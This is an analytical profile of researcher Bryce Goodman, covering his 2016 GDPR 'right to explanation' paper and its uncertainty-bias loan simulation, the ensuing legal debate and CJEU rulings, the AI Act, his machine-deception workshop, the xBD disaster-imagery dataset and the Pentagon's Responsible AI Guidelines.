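# Bryce Goodman on the right to explanation, responsible defense AI and the limits of machine decisions

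## Bryce Goodman and the 2016 paper on EU rules for algorithms

Bryce Goodman is a researcher in the philosophy and policy of artificial intelligence, best known as co-author of a short 2016 paper on European data protection law. Goodman studied philosophy, politics and economics at New College, Oxford, from 2007 to 2010, co-founded a clean-technology company, and later returned to Oxford for a master's degree. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's page *Bryce Goodman*, the degree ran from October 2015 to September 2016, and Goodman was a research associate at the institute from August 2016 to November 2019. The master's thesis dealt with algorithmic discrimination and explainability, according to Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, supervised the thesis and soon afterwards co-wrote a rebuttal of the 2016 paper's main legal claim.

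In 2017, according to the course-listing site Coursalytics, Goodman joined the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys and tests commercial technology for the US military. Goodman served as its chief strategist for AI and machine learning but seems to have left that post, since the profile at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI lists it among past roles. Goodman began a doctorate in philosophy in 2020. Coursalytics gives 2024 as the end date, but that was probably a forecast, because the institute's *Institute team* page, which is recent enough to name a visiting fellow for the summer term of 2026, still lists Goodman as a doctoral candidate. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also lists Goodman as a co-author based at Oxford.

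Goodman became known for *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), which he wrote with Seth Flaxman, then in Oxford's statistics department. They wrote for machine learning researchers, few of whom had any reason to read EU law, and *AI Magazine* published the journal version in 2017. Half of the paper concerns a person's right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, and it started a dispute that *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019) describes as one between two Oxford groups. The other half, on discrimination, drew less criticism and contains the paper's only simulation.

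### The law the paper reads

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. It governs personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Most of its text concerns how organisations collect and store such data, but Goodman and Flaxman focused on profiling, the law's term for automated processing that evaluates some aspect of a person, such as health, reliability, preferences or performance at work. Credit scoring is profiling, and a music service's guess at a listener's taste probably is too.

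The first paragraph of Article 22 gives people a right to be spared decisions that rest on automated processing alone, whether or not it involves profiling, if such a decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The second paragraph allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still provide safeguards, which include at least human intervention, a chance for the person to state their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must set out the safeguards itself.

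A fourth paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data. Even a decision that falls under one of the three exceptions may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or there is a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. Article 9 lists the sensitive categories as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identifies a person, health, sex life and sexual orientation.

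The 1995 Data Protection Directive had contained a similar rule about automated decisions, but hardly anyone had noticed it. Goodman and Flaxman give several reasons why the GDPR's version would be harder to ignore. A directive sets goals that each member state writes into its own law, and some states had treated the old rule as a ban, others as a right to challenge a decision and ask for a human. A regulation is itself the law in every member state. (Some national variation remains, because Article 22 still lets national law authorise automated decisions.) The directive also set no maximum fine, while the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, which could mean billions for the largest technology companies. The GDPR also applies to companies with headquarters outside the EU.

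In the journal version, Goodman and Flaxman added a list of remedies that make the rules easier for individuals to use. People can complain to a regulator where they live or work, take the regulator or the company to court, claim compensation, and have a non-profit group do all this on their behalf. These remedies matter for the argument about discrimination because someone refused a loan rarely has the means to investigate the lender's model alone.

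### The dilemma over discrimination

Profiling sorts people into groups and treats them according to their group. Goodman and Flaxman call this inherently discriminatory "in a certain sense", but that sense is mild, since a lender who distinguishes reliable from unreliable borrowers is also sorting. The trouble starts with the training data. If a society has excluded some people from credit or jobs, its records reflect that exclusion, and a classifier that fits them accurately will reproduce it while appearing objective.

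The GDPR addresses this in Article 22(4) and Recital 71. A recital is a paragraph in the preamble of an EU law that explains the law's purpose but is not itself binding. Recital 71 calls on organisations to take technical and organisational measures that prevent, among other things, "discriminatory effects" from the processing of sensitive data. Goodman and Flaxman mention that recitals are not law, but write in the same sentence that this one "explicitly requires" the measures, which is a stronger claim than a recital can support. The binding text is Article 22(4), which restricts decisions "based on" special categories of data.

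Goodman and Flaxman set out two interpretations of what the rule requires. On the *minimal* one, it covers only variables that are sensitive on their face, so a lender could comply by deleting the column for ethnic origin. But if residents of some districts mostly belong to one ethnic group, a model that uses postcodes can produce much the same decisions as a model that uses ethnicity. On the *maximal* interpretation, the rule also covers every variable that correlates with a sensitive one. The lender would then have to delete postcodes too, and would lose a good deal of legitimate information, because postcodes also help to predict who will default for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. In a large dataset, nearly everything correlates with something on the Article 9 list. Goodman and Flaxman cite consultants from Deloitte who told a conference of actuaries that shopping histories and similar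 data could predict a life insurance applicant's health about as accurately as a medical exam. Health is sensitive data, so on the maximal interpretation an insurer would have to discard the shopping histories. It might also be impossible to find all such correlations in advance.

Hence the dilemma: the first interpretation makes the rule ineffective and the second makes it infeasible.

Both versions of the paper mistakenly name finances as an example of the sensitive information in Article 9, though the list they quote doesn't include finances. The error is small, but the list also omits sex, age and marital status, which discrimination law commonly protects. Even under the maximal interpretation, perfectly enforced, these provisions would let a lender use a person's sex unless another law prohibited it.

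The recital also allows a third interpretation. The first two restrict which data a model may use, but the recital's phrase is "discriminatory effects", and effects are found in a model's output. On the third reading, an organisation may keep the postcode but has to check what the finished model does to people of different ethnic origin, and fix it if the result is discriminatory. EU equality law has long had a similar test, called indirect discrimination. A neutral-looking rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. That test does not force a choice between ignoring proxies and banning them all.

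Some evidence suggests that it is better to examine an algorithm's output than its inputs. *Big Data and Discrimination*, a law review article, reports a simulation built on real mortgage data in which limiting the characteristics an algorithm could use did little to reduce disparities between groups, and could even widen the gaps in price. The gaps can widen when a score understates how reliably members of a minority repay, because a model can correct for this only if its data includes a column showing who belongs to the minority. If this happens, deleting that column, as the minimal interpretation requires, hurts the people it was meant to protect. The article proposes testing an algorithm's pricing rules in a controlled environment before anyone uses them.

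The third reading has its own problems. To compare outcomes by ethnic origin, a lender has to know its applicants' ethnic origin, and Article 9 is meant to make that data hard to collect. Someone also has to decide which differences count as discriminatory, a question Goodman discusses further in his later work. So the dilemma is weaker than Goodman and Flaxman made it look, though it still defeats any attempt to solve the problem by deleting columns of data. They thought it premature to give up on non-discrimination rules, and they moved from discrimination to explanation by arguing that people would have to understand how a given model comes to discriminate before they could choose a remedy.

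### Uncertainty bias

Goodman and Flaxman argue that deleting variables does not affect another form of disadvantage, which they call uncertainty bias. It occurs only when few members of a group appear in the data, which makes predictions about that group less certain, and the decision rule is risk averse, meaning that it favours the more certain of two equally good predictions.

Economists had described something close to this in labour markets decades earlier, and the paper cites that literature. The lecture slides *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality* explain that a noisier signal of quality is enough to steer risk-averse firms away from a group, even if its members are just as good on average. The slides also describe Lundberg and Startz's further step, in which members of that group have less reason to invest in schooling because employers can't judge the result as clearly, so a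 difference in measurement can lead to a difference in skill.

For their loan simulation, Goodman and Flaxman repeatedly generated synthetic datasets of 500 white and non-white people, varying the share who were non-white. Everyone had the same true chance of repaying, 95%. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, estimated each person's probability of repayment along with a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is. The simulated lender had no prejudice and approved a loan only if the *lower end* of that interval was above 90%. White applicants always got their loans, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30% of the population.

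Goodman and Flaxman do not derive the 30% figure in their paper, but a separate hand calculation comes out close. Logistic regression works on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1−p)). A repayment rate of 95% is 2.94 on that scale, and the 90% threshold is 2.20. If a group has n people in the data and exactly 95% of them repaid, the standard error of the group's estimated log-odds is 1/√(n × 0.95 × 0.05). The lower end of the interval is 1.96 standard errors below 2.94.

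In a dataset with 100 non-white and 400 white people, the standard error for the non-white group is 0.459, so the lower end is 2.94 − 0.90 = 2.04, or 88.5% as a probability. This is under 90%, so the lender refuses. For the white group, the standard error is half as large and the lower end is 92.4%, so the lender approves. The same calculation for other mixes gives the following results.

| Non-white share of 500 people | Lower end, non-white | Lower end, white | Non-white applicants |
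|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (50 people) | 84.2% | 92.6% | refused |
| 20% (100 people) | 88.5% | 92.4% | refused |
| 29% (145 people) | 90.0% | 92.2% | borderline |
| 50% (250 people) | 91.5% | 91.5% | approved |

The cutoff falls at about 145 people, or 29% of the sample, which agrees well with the paper.

The calculation also shows that the cutoff is a number of people rather than a percentage, which the paper passes over. With 5,000 records instead of 500, the group would still need about 145 members, which is under 3% of the total. A model this simple would therefore not show this bias against any large ethnic minority at a bank with millions of customers. Goodman and Flaxman partly answer this by arguing that real models combine occupation, location, spending habits and more, and that rare combinations will have few observations however big the dataset gets. That seems right, and it moves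 the problem from large minorities to people with unusual profiles, who may or may not belong to a group that the law protects.

The table assumes that exactly 95% of each group repaid, but the rate varies by chance in real samples. If 97 of the 100 non-white people repay, the lower end rises to 91.1% and the lender approves all of them. At least that many repay in about one sample in four. The statement that non-white applicants get no credit below 30% is therefore best read as describing the typical sample.

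The example as described does not seem to support Goodman and Flaxman's claim that removing sensitive variables does not help. Group membership appears to be the only thing that distinguishes one applicant from another. If it is deleted, the model pools all 500 people, the lower end becomes 92.7% for everybody, and everybody gets a loan. The minimal interpretation, which Goodman and Flaxman had just dismissed as ineffective, therefore works in this toy case. Their claim needs a setting with many variables, where members of a minority can still fall into sparsely populated regions of the data after the sensitive column is removed. They describe that setting in a few sentences but do not simulate it.

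They add that some systems keep learning from the cases they accept, which may be the most important mechanism in practice. A lender learns whether someone repays only after lending to that person, so a group that gets no loans adds no new records while the other group keeps gaining them. A small initial imbalance then grows, even though both groups are equally likely to default.

A lender has two fairly ordinary remedies. It could judge applicants by the estimate itself, 95%, instead of the lower end of the interval, and would then approve everyone. Or it could collect more data on the scarce group. According to a footnote in the paper, researchers in public health and public policy sometimes oversample minorities because even a perfectly random sample contains few members of a small group. Neither remedy requires explaining an individual decision, but someone has to notice the problem first,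 and a list of the model's inputs would not reveal it.

### What Goodman argued alone

The idea of uncertainty bias seems to be Goodman's own. The 2016 version introduces it as "what we term" uncertainty bias, while the journal version credits a solo paper by Goodman on economic models of discrimination. The Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics lists that paper, *Economic Models of (Algorithmic) Discrimination*, with a best paper award from the 2016 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), a major machine learning conference. It also lists a second solo paper from the conference, *A Step Towards Accountable Algorithms?*, on discrimination and the GDPR.

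Goodman's longest solo piece, the fourteen-page law journal article *Discrimination, Data Sanitisation and Auditing* (2016), connects algorithmic discrimination with the economics literature and assesses how well the GDPR addresses it. It argues that auditing algorithms has an important part in filling the gaps the regulation leaves. Data sanitisation, the method targeted by the joint paper's dilemma, means removing sensitive variables, and perhaps their proxies, from a dataset before training. The joint paper cites work on auditing but makes human-intelligible explanation its main answer. Goodman's solo article emphasizes auditing instead, which fits the third reading of the rule far better. An auditor who ran the loan example would see approval rates of 100% and 0% side by side without needing to understand the regression.

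The regulators also came to favour testing. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, recommended algorithmic auditing in its guidelines on automated decisions. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) quotes the guidelines as recommending that organisations test their algorithms to prove that they perform as intended and do not produce discriminatory, erroneous or unjustified results. This recommendation concerns outcomes and avoids both problems in the dilemma.

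Goodman and Flaxman welcomed the law despite the difficulties they raised. They called the problems it creates for machine learning "good problems to have" because they push researchers towards algorithms that are transparent and fair as well as efficient. They also argued that algorithms, "properly applied", could be more accurate, more transparent and fairer than the people they replace. Research has found that race and irrelevant circumstances influence judges and other decision-makers, and discrimination is already common in lending and other sectors where profiling might be used. Goodman and Flaxman argued that people can at least sometimes find and correct the bias in an algorithm.

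Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues later made a similar case at greater length in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), and saw algorithms as a potential counterweight to human discrimination. The strongest argument for this view is that a tester can run a model on thousands of invented applicants before it decides about a real one, which nobody can do with a loan officer. But human and algorithmic bias are harder to separate than Goodman and Flaxman suggest. In their own simulation, the regression only did the arithmetic, while a person chose the 90% threshold and decided to apply it to the bottom of the interval.

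## Whether the GDPR gives a right to explanation

An applicant rejected by the simulated lender would want to know why. In the other half of their paper, Goodman and Flaxman argued that EU law would soon entitle people to an answer. No article of the GDPR names a "right to explanation", so they had to piece it together from provisions on other matters.

Articles 13 to 15 set out what an organisation must tell people when it obtains their data and what it must provide when they ask. If it makes automated decisions, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 requires safeguards, including a way to contest the decision. Goodman and Flaxman treated these safeguards as going beyond access and notification, and remarked that Article 22 hardly elaborates on them. They then took the phrase about logic from Articles 13 and 14 and asked what it takes to explain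 an algorithm's decision. In about two sentences, they moved from information about a system's logic to an explanation of a decision, and most of the later dispute is about that step.

### What an explanation would have to contain

Goodman and Flaxman gave more attention to the technical question. They took three barriers to transparency from Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of algorithms. Companies may conceal how they decide, and most people could not read the code even if they had it. The third barrier is that machine learning optimises over many variables at once, which does not match the way people reason, so even an expert might not understand a decision when the company conceals nothing. Goodman and Flaxman thought that Article 13 partly addressed concealment, and that Article 12, which demands clear and accessible language, addressed the lack of technical literacy. They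 left the mismatch to the people who choose and design algorithms.

Goodman and Flaxman held that an adequate explanation must at least show how input features relate to predictions. It should let someone answer questions such as which features matter most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority. A linear model is easy to explain this way. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, is harder, and neural networks are perhaps the hardest. They saw promise in methods that estimate each input's influence by querying a trained model from outside.

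The minimum, an account of how inputs relate to *predictions*, is too low for their own loan example. It would not reveal the problem there, because both groups get about the same prediction and the refusals come from the lender's cautious approval rule. An explanation has to cover every step from the data to the decision, including what happens after the model makes its prediction.

### How the claim softened

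Goodman and Flaxman weakened the claim as they revised the paper. In the abstract they posted in June 2016, they predicted that the law "will also create" the right, as quoted by the technology blog Techdirt in *Activists Cheer On EU's 'Right To An Explanation' For Algorithmic Decisions* (2016). They then changed the wording to "will also effectively create", a partial concession that no article creates the right expressly. In the 2017 journal version, written less than a year before the GDPR took effect, they wrote that the law "may also effectively create" it.

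Another change to the abstract is just as important. In the earlier wording, a user could ask about an algorithmic decision "that was made about them", which might mean any decision. The journal version replaces this with "significantly affects them", which is much closer to the scope of Article 22. But the argument in the body of the paper hardly changed. Even the journal version describes the GDPR as reaffirming, on the surface, a right to explanation in the 1995 directive, although the directive's article on automated decisions contained no such right.

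A draft of the main rebuttal had been circulating since around the start of 2017. It may have prompted the word "may" in the journal version, though that version does not cite it.

### The case against the right

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disputed the claim in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). By then it had spread well beyond machine learning. They list the UK's data protection regulator and committees of the House of Commons and the European Parliament among those who had made it.

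Wachter and colleagues began by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. An explanation of *system functionality* covers how a system works, such as the types of data a credit score uses and what lenders do with the score. An explanation of a *specific decision* covers one person's case, including the data that affected the decision and the weight each item carried. Before a decision, a company can explain only the system, but afterwards it can explain both. Wachter and colleagues allowed one exception, for simple or linear models that a company discloses in full, since people can then work out their own result in advance.

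The popular claim was about specific decisions, explained afterwards. Wachter and colleagues looked for a legal basis in three places.

Wachter and colleagues first noted that the safeguards listed in Article 22(3) do not include an explanation, which appears only in Recital 71. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule", and Wachter and colleagues saw no ambiguity in the list of minimum safeguards for the recital to resolve. They also argued that the omission was deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed putting a right to an explanation in the binding article. In 2014 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, suggested putting it in a recital instead, and the final text followed the Council.

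Wachter and colleagues next considered Articles 13 and 14, which require companies to notify people. Companies have to give this notice around the time they collect the data, before any decision, so it can only describe the system. Wachter and colleagues also rejected the link that Goodman and Flaxman had drawn between these articles and the safeguards in Article 22, because the articles refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22, while the safeguards are in paragraph 3.

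That left the right of access in Article 15, which people can use at any time. Its wording repeats that of Articles 13 and 14. Wachter and colleagues concluded that this right too covered only a system's general functioning, based on how national law and courts had treated access under the 1995 directive. They called the result a limited "right to be informed".

They added that even if Recital 71 were binding, it would apply only to the *solely* automated decisions that Article 22 covers. It was also unclear whether Article 22 prohibits such decisions outright or merely lets people object to them.

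This reading of Article 22 is convincing, and the drafting history is hard to dismiss. The argument is weaker on Article 15. People usually ask for access after something has gone wrong, so the argument from timing does not apply, and "the logic involved" could as easily mean the logic behind a particular decision. Wachter and colleagues also conceded that courts might read a right to explanation into the "suitable measures" that Article 22(3) requires. They did not oppose the right as policy, and ended by recommending legislative steps to make automated decisions more transparent and accountable.

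### Two replies

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered both papers in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They objected that Goodman and Flaxman had asserted a right without deriving it from the text, and that Wachter and colleagues had then attacked that version of the right. Selbst and Powles argued that the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. In their view, the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least enable that person to use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so someone who understands the system well and knows the input data can work out the decision.

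In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a more practical doubt, which would apply even if the GDPR clearly granted a right to explanation. They argued that such a right is probably not the remedy people are looking for. They feared a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives individuals a right that few of them have the time or expertise to use. Discrimination also tends to show up across groups, so one person's explanation may reveal nothing about it. Edwards and Veale saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to assess the impact of risky processing in advance and the provisions on certification. Their position is close to that of Goodman's solo article on auditing, and further from that of the joint paper.

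### The courts take it up

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA declined to explain in any detail how it had calculated the score, arguing that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe no explanation and the lender, which does owe one, would not know how the score was calculated.

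The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Goodman and Flaxman had read it that way in 2016, while Wachter and colleagues had considered the point open. The ruling did not settle what an explanation must contain. The CJEU had put the Vienna court's questions on hold until it ruled, and the Vienna court then maintained them.

Those questions led to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances inadequate. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose the logic involved. The agency pleaded trade secrecy but lost in an Austrian court in 2019. It had told CK the score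 and said it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court found that this did not show how the score had been produced. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough.

CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to specify what the agency had to supply. The expert's list included CK's data for each factor, the value each factor had received, the ranges within which different data got the same value, and the mathematical formula. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check all this. There was good reason to check, because the score the agency had disclosed to CK indicated *very good* credit, although the operator had acted on an assessment that CK could not be relied on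 to pay €10 a month.

### What the customer must be told

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced. The judges first examined the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" and found that, across the EU's languages, it was broad enough to cover all relevant information about the procedure and principles behind a result. They then considered its purpose, reasoning that people cannot make full use of their right to contest an automated decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The judges cited Recital 71 only after making these arguments.

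In CK's case, the agency must explain concisely and clearly which personal data it used and the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the model is complex. Sending the formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, since a customer would understand neither. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. The expert had mentioned date of birth, address and sex among the data, so in a hypothetical example, the agency might tell CK that the same person at another address would have got the contract. CK can also demand the assessment that the operator received, and the agency must explain why it differs from the flattering score.

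Trade secrets may limit how much of this CK sees, but the agency does not decide the limit. If it believes the answer contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The judge could therefore see other people's scores from the expert's list without CK seeing them. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

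Goodman and Flaxman were right about the outcome on the main question of 2016 and 2017. People have a right to an explanation of a particular automated decision after it happens, which Wachter and colleagues had denied. But the Court based this on the right of access, which Goodman and Flaxman had distinguished from the safeguards they wanted to explain, and on the argument from purpose that Selbst and Powles had made. The ruling also gives Wachter and colleagues some support, because the Court used Recital 71 to interpret a binding article and not as a rule in its own right. They were also right that people would receive properly limited information, since the Court did not give CK a right to the algorithm.

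Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had already suggested showing people how changed data would alter a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, published soon after their rebuttal, proposed these "counterfactual" explanations as something companies could offer whether or not the law required it. In the 2016 loan simulation, a counterfactual would do better than Goodman and Flaxman's own minimum. Changing a refused applicant's group from non-white to white turns the refusal into an approval, which shows that the decision depended on race. But the method relies on companies to choose which changes to report, and a lender would be unlikely to report that one. Edwards and Veale's worry about relying on individuals also seems sound, since CK was still in court more than five years after winning the 2019 ruling.

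### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act creates an explicit right to explanation. It applies to most of the systems that Annex III lists as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. If an organisation uses such a system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, affected people who believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

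Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that are not solely automated. A bank that has an employee sign off on each refusal might escape Article 22 of the GDPR, but it would still owe an explanation under Article 86. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which in CK's case would be the phone operator. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so CK would still rely mainly on the GDPR. The agency's scoring also might not count as AI, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people.

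Article 86 will probably have little effect for another year. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, one part of which amends the AI Act and the other data rules, including the GDPR. The AI part is now law. Parliament approved it in mid-June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

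The GDPR part was still under negotiation in late 2026. The Commission wanted to recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted to clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for a company like CK's phone operator to automate its refusals. The member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to the digital rights network EDRi in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. As White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), talks on a final text must wait until Parliament settles its position. Until those talks conclude, Article 22 applies as the EU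 adopted it in 2016.

Because the CJEU placed the right to explanation in Article 15, any change to the right of access could matter more to someone like CK than a change to Article 22. The Commission also proposed letting organisations refuse access requests they consider abusive because the person is using them for purposes other than data protection. Workers have used such requests in disputes with employers. Muna Turki, writing for netzpolitik.org in November 2026, gave the example of Uber drivers defending their employment rights. Turki also reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the package would weaken workers' data protection. A company that received a request like CK's might argue that the customer cared about the phone contract, not the data, although the CJEU has held that the main purpose of asking about the logic of a decision is to contest it.

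## Machine deception, disaster imagery and the Pentagon's AI guidelines

CK had to go to court to find out how an algorithm worked, but a large buyer can ask before it signs the contract. Goodman joined one such buyer, the DIU. The problems there were less about what people are owed after a decision than about whether a system is fit to use.

### The Machine Deception workshop

In December 2017 Goodman co-organised a workshop on machine deception at the NIPS conference. Quartz (2017) names Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics and governance programme, as another co-organiser. It also lists Ian Goodfellow, a Google researcher known for work on machine learning security, among the "speakers and co-organizers", without saying which he was.

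The abstract for the NeurIPS workshop *Machine Deception* defines machine deception as the capacity of machine learning systems to manipulate people or other machines into accepting false information. It covers three cases. A machine can deceive another machine, as when bots post automatically to push content up a social network's rankings. A person can deceive a machine, for instance with a sticker that makes a self-driving car misread a stop sign, though this example doesn't really fit the definition because the machine is the one being deceived. A machine can also help to deceive a person, with realistic fake audio or video.

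Goodman's remarks to Quartz were mostly about systems that people can fool. Goodman argued that technology companies chase small gains in accuracy, then use the winning algorithms for critical tasks although nobody has optimised them for security. Open-source release spreads the weaknesses further. Goodman wanted a standard measure of how well an algorithm resists attack, which did not yet exist. The complaint also applies outside security, since a system can do very well on the measure its makers chose and badly on something they never measured, as happened with Goodman's next project.

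### Satellite images of damaged buildings

After an earthquake or a hurricane, responders need to know within a day or two which buildings are damaged, but checking on foot is slow and dangerous. *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) presented a dataset for training models to identify them from satellite images. Goodman was one of the paper's nine authors, who came from the DIU, Carnegie Mellon University and the company CrowdAI.

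The dataset pairs images from before and after 19 disasters. Annotators outlined each building in the earlier image, laid the outlines over the later one, and gave every building one of four grades: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed. Experts from disaster agencies then checked a sample, found 2–3% of the grades wrong and corrected them. The dataset covers 45,362 square kilometres and has 850,736 building outlines. The paper's counts of graded and unclassified buildings add up to 425,368, exactly half the number of outlines, so each building was probably counted twice, once in each image of a pair.

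The DIU used xBD for a public prize contest called xView2. Finding buildings counted for 30% of the score and grading the damage for 70%. Both parts used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. For the damage part, the organisers took the harmonic mean of the four grades' F1 scores, which drops sharply if a model fails on any one grade. This mattered because about three-quarters of the buildings were undamaged. A model that called every building undamaged would be right about 75% of the time but could not score more than 0.3 overall.

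*A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan, 2024) reports the winning entry's results, which can be compared with those of the organisers' baseline model.

| | Starting model | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|
| F1, no damage | 0.663 | 0.929 |
| F1, minor damage | 0.144 | 0.615 |
| F1, major damage | 0.009 | 0.778 |
| F1, destroyed | 0.466 | 0.872 |
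| Overall score | 0.265 | 0.804 |

Gupta and colleagues call their overall figure a weighted F1 score, but the contest's formula gives almost the same number from their results (about 0.26), so their total and the winner's seem comparable. The baseline model found fewer than one in 200 of the buildings with major damage, and the winner did far better. The contest's web page, the Defense Innovation Unit's *xView Challenge Series*, reports an "80% damage assessment success rate" and says the winner was 266% more accurate than the baseline. Neither figure is quite right on these numbers, because the winner's 0.804 is a score rather than a share of buildings, and it is about three times the baseline, or roughly 200% higher.

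A bigger problem with the score is that the contest tested models on new images of disasters that were also in the training data, while a rescue team always faces a new disaster. Gerard and colleagues rearranged the data so that no test disaster appeared in training, then retrained one of the winner's models and a simplified version of it. Both performed much worse, especially at recognising minor and major damage. This is partly because the mix of damage differs so much between disasters. Wildfires mostly destroy a building or leave it undamaged, whereas more than half of the building area in the Hurricane Matthew images had minor damage. Minor damage also looks different on a large, expensive house than on low-income housing. This resembles the sparse-data problem in Goodman and Flaxman's loan example, except that here the predictions themselves are worse, which creates a disadvantage even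 without a cautious lender.

Responders have used the models anyway, including during the Australian bushfires of 2019–2020, the California wildfires of 2020 and coastal hurricanes, according to the Defense Innovation Unit. Search and rescue teams in Turkey also used the tool, according to Risk and Resilience Hub, which draws on MIT Technology Review. It gives an estimated accuracy of up to 90%, but that is a best-case figure and a poor guide to accuracy on a typical street. Ritwik Gupta, the dataset's lead author, acknowledged that getting ground teams to start using the tool had been a challenge. A rough map may still be much better than waiting for eyewitness reports, provided the teams know how rough it is.

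### From principles to worksheets

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Smith (2022), in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, sets out their wording:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
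- **Traceable:** relevant personnel understand the technology adequately, with methods and data sources that others can audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

These principles are hard to object to, but it is also hard to tell from them whether a given system complies. The Next Web (2020) complained that they put no restrictions on how the military could use AI in war, and that the last one sounded like little more than an off switch.

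The DIU began turning the principles into a procedure in March 2020. It released the Responsible AI Guidelines on 15 November 2021, according to Crowell & Moring's *DIU Issues Step-by-Step Guidelines for Defense Stakeholders to Responsibly Use AI* (2021). Goodman co-wrote them, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute collaborated. The guidelines consist of worksheets for the planning, development and deployment phases. The company selling the system, the military office that wants it and the DIU's programme manager must all address the worksheets' questions.

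The DIU's workshop materials use a pizza-delivery drone as the practice case. The answers below are invented examples of the work each phase involves.

In *planning*, the team defines the task, a measure of success and a baseline, and identifies who will use the system and whom it could harm. For the drone, the baseline might be a driver in a car, and the measure might be the share of pizzas that arrive intact within 30 minutes. The stakeholders include customers, but the people most at risk are pedestrians under the flight path, whom a customer survey would miss. The team estimates how likely a crash is and how bad it would be, and decides how to roll the system back if it fails, perhaps by returning to cars. The team does all this before building anything, so that if the car is better, it can find out before spending money on a drone.

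In *development*, the team deals with flawed data and plans how to audit the system. If all the training images of landing spots come from suburban gardens, the drone may do badly at blocks of flats. An average success rate would hide this if most orders came from houses, so the audit plan needs a separate figure for flats. The team would also want to know whether a prankster could print a fake landing marker, a version of the stop-sign problem from the 2017 workshop.

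In *deployment*, the team checks that new data does not degrade performance and reassesses possible harms. If a drone tested in summer first encounters snow in December, for example, someone has to notice the change, know at what failure rate to ground the fleet, and have the authority to do it.

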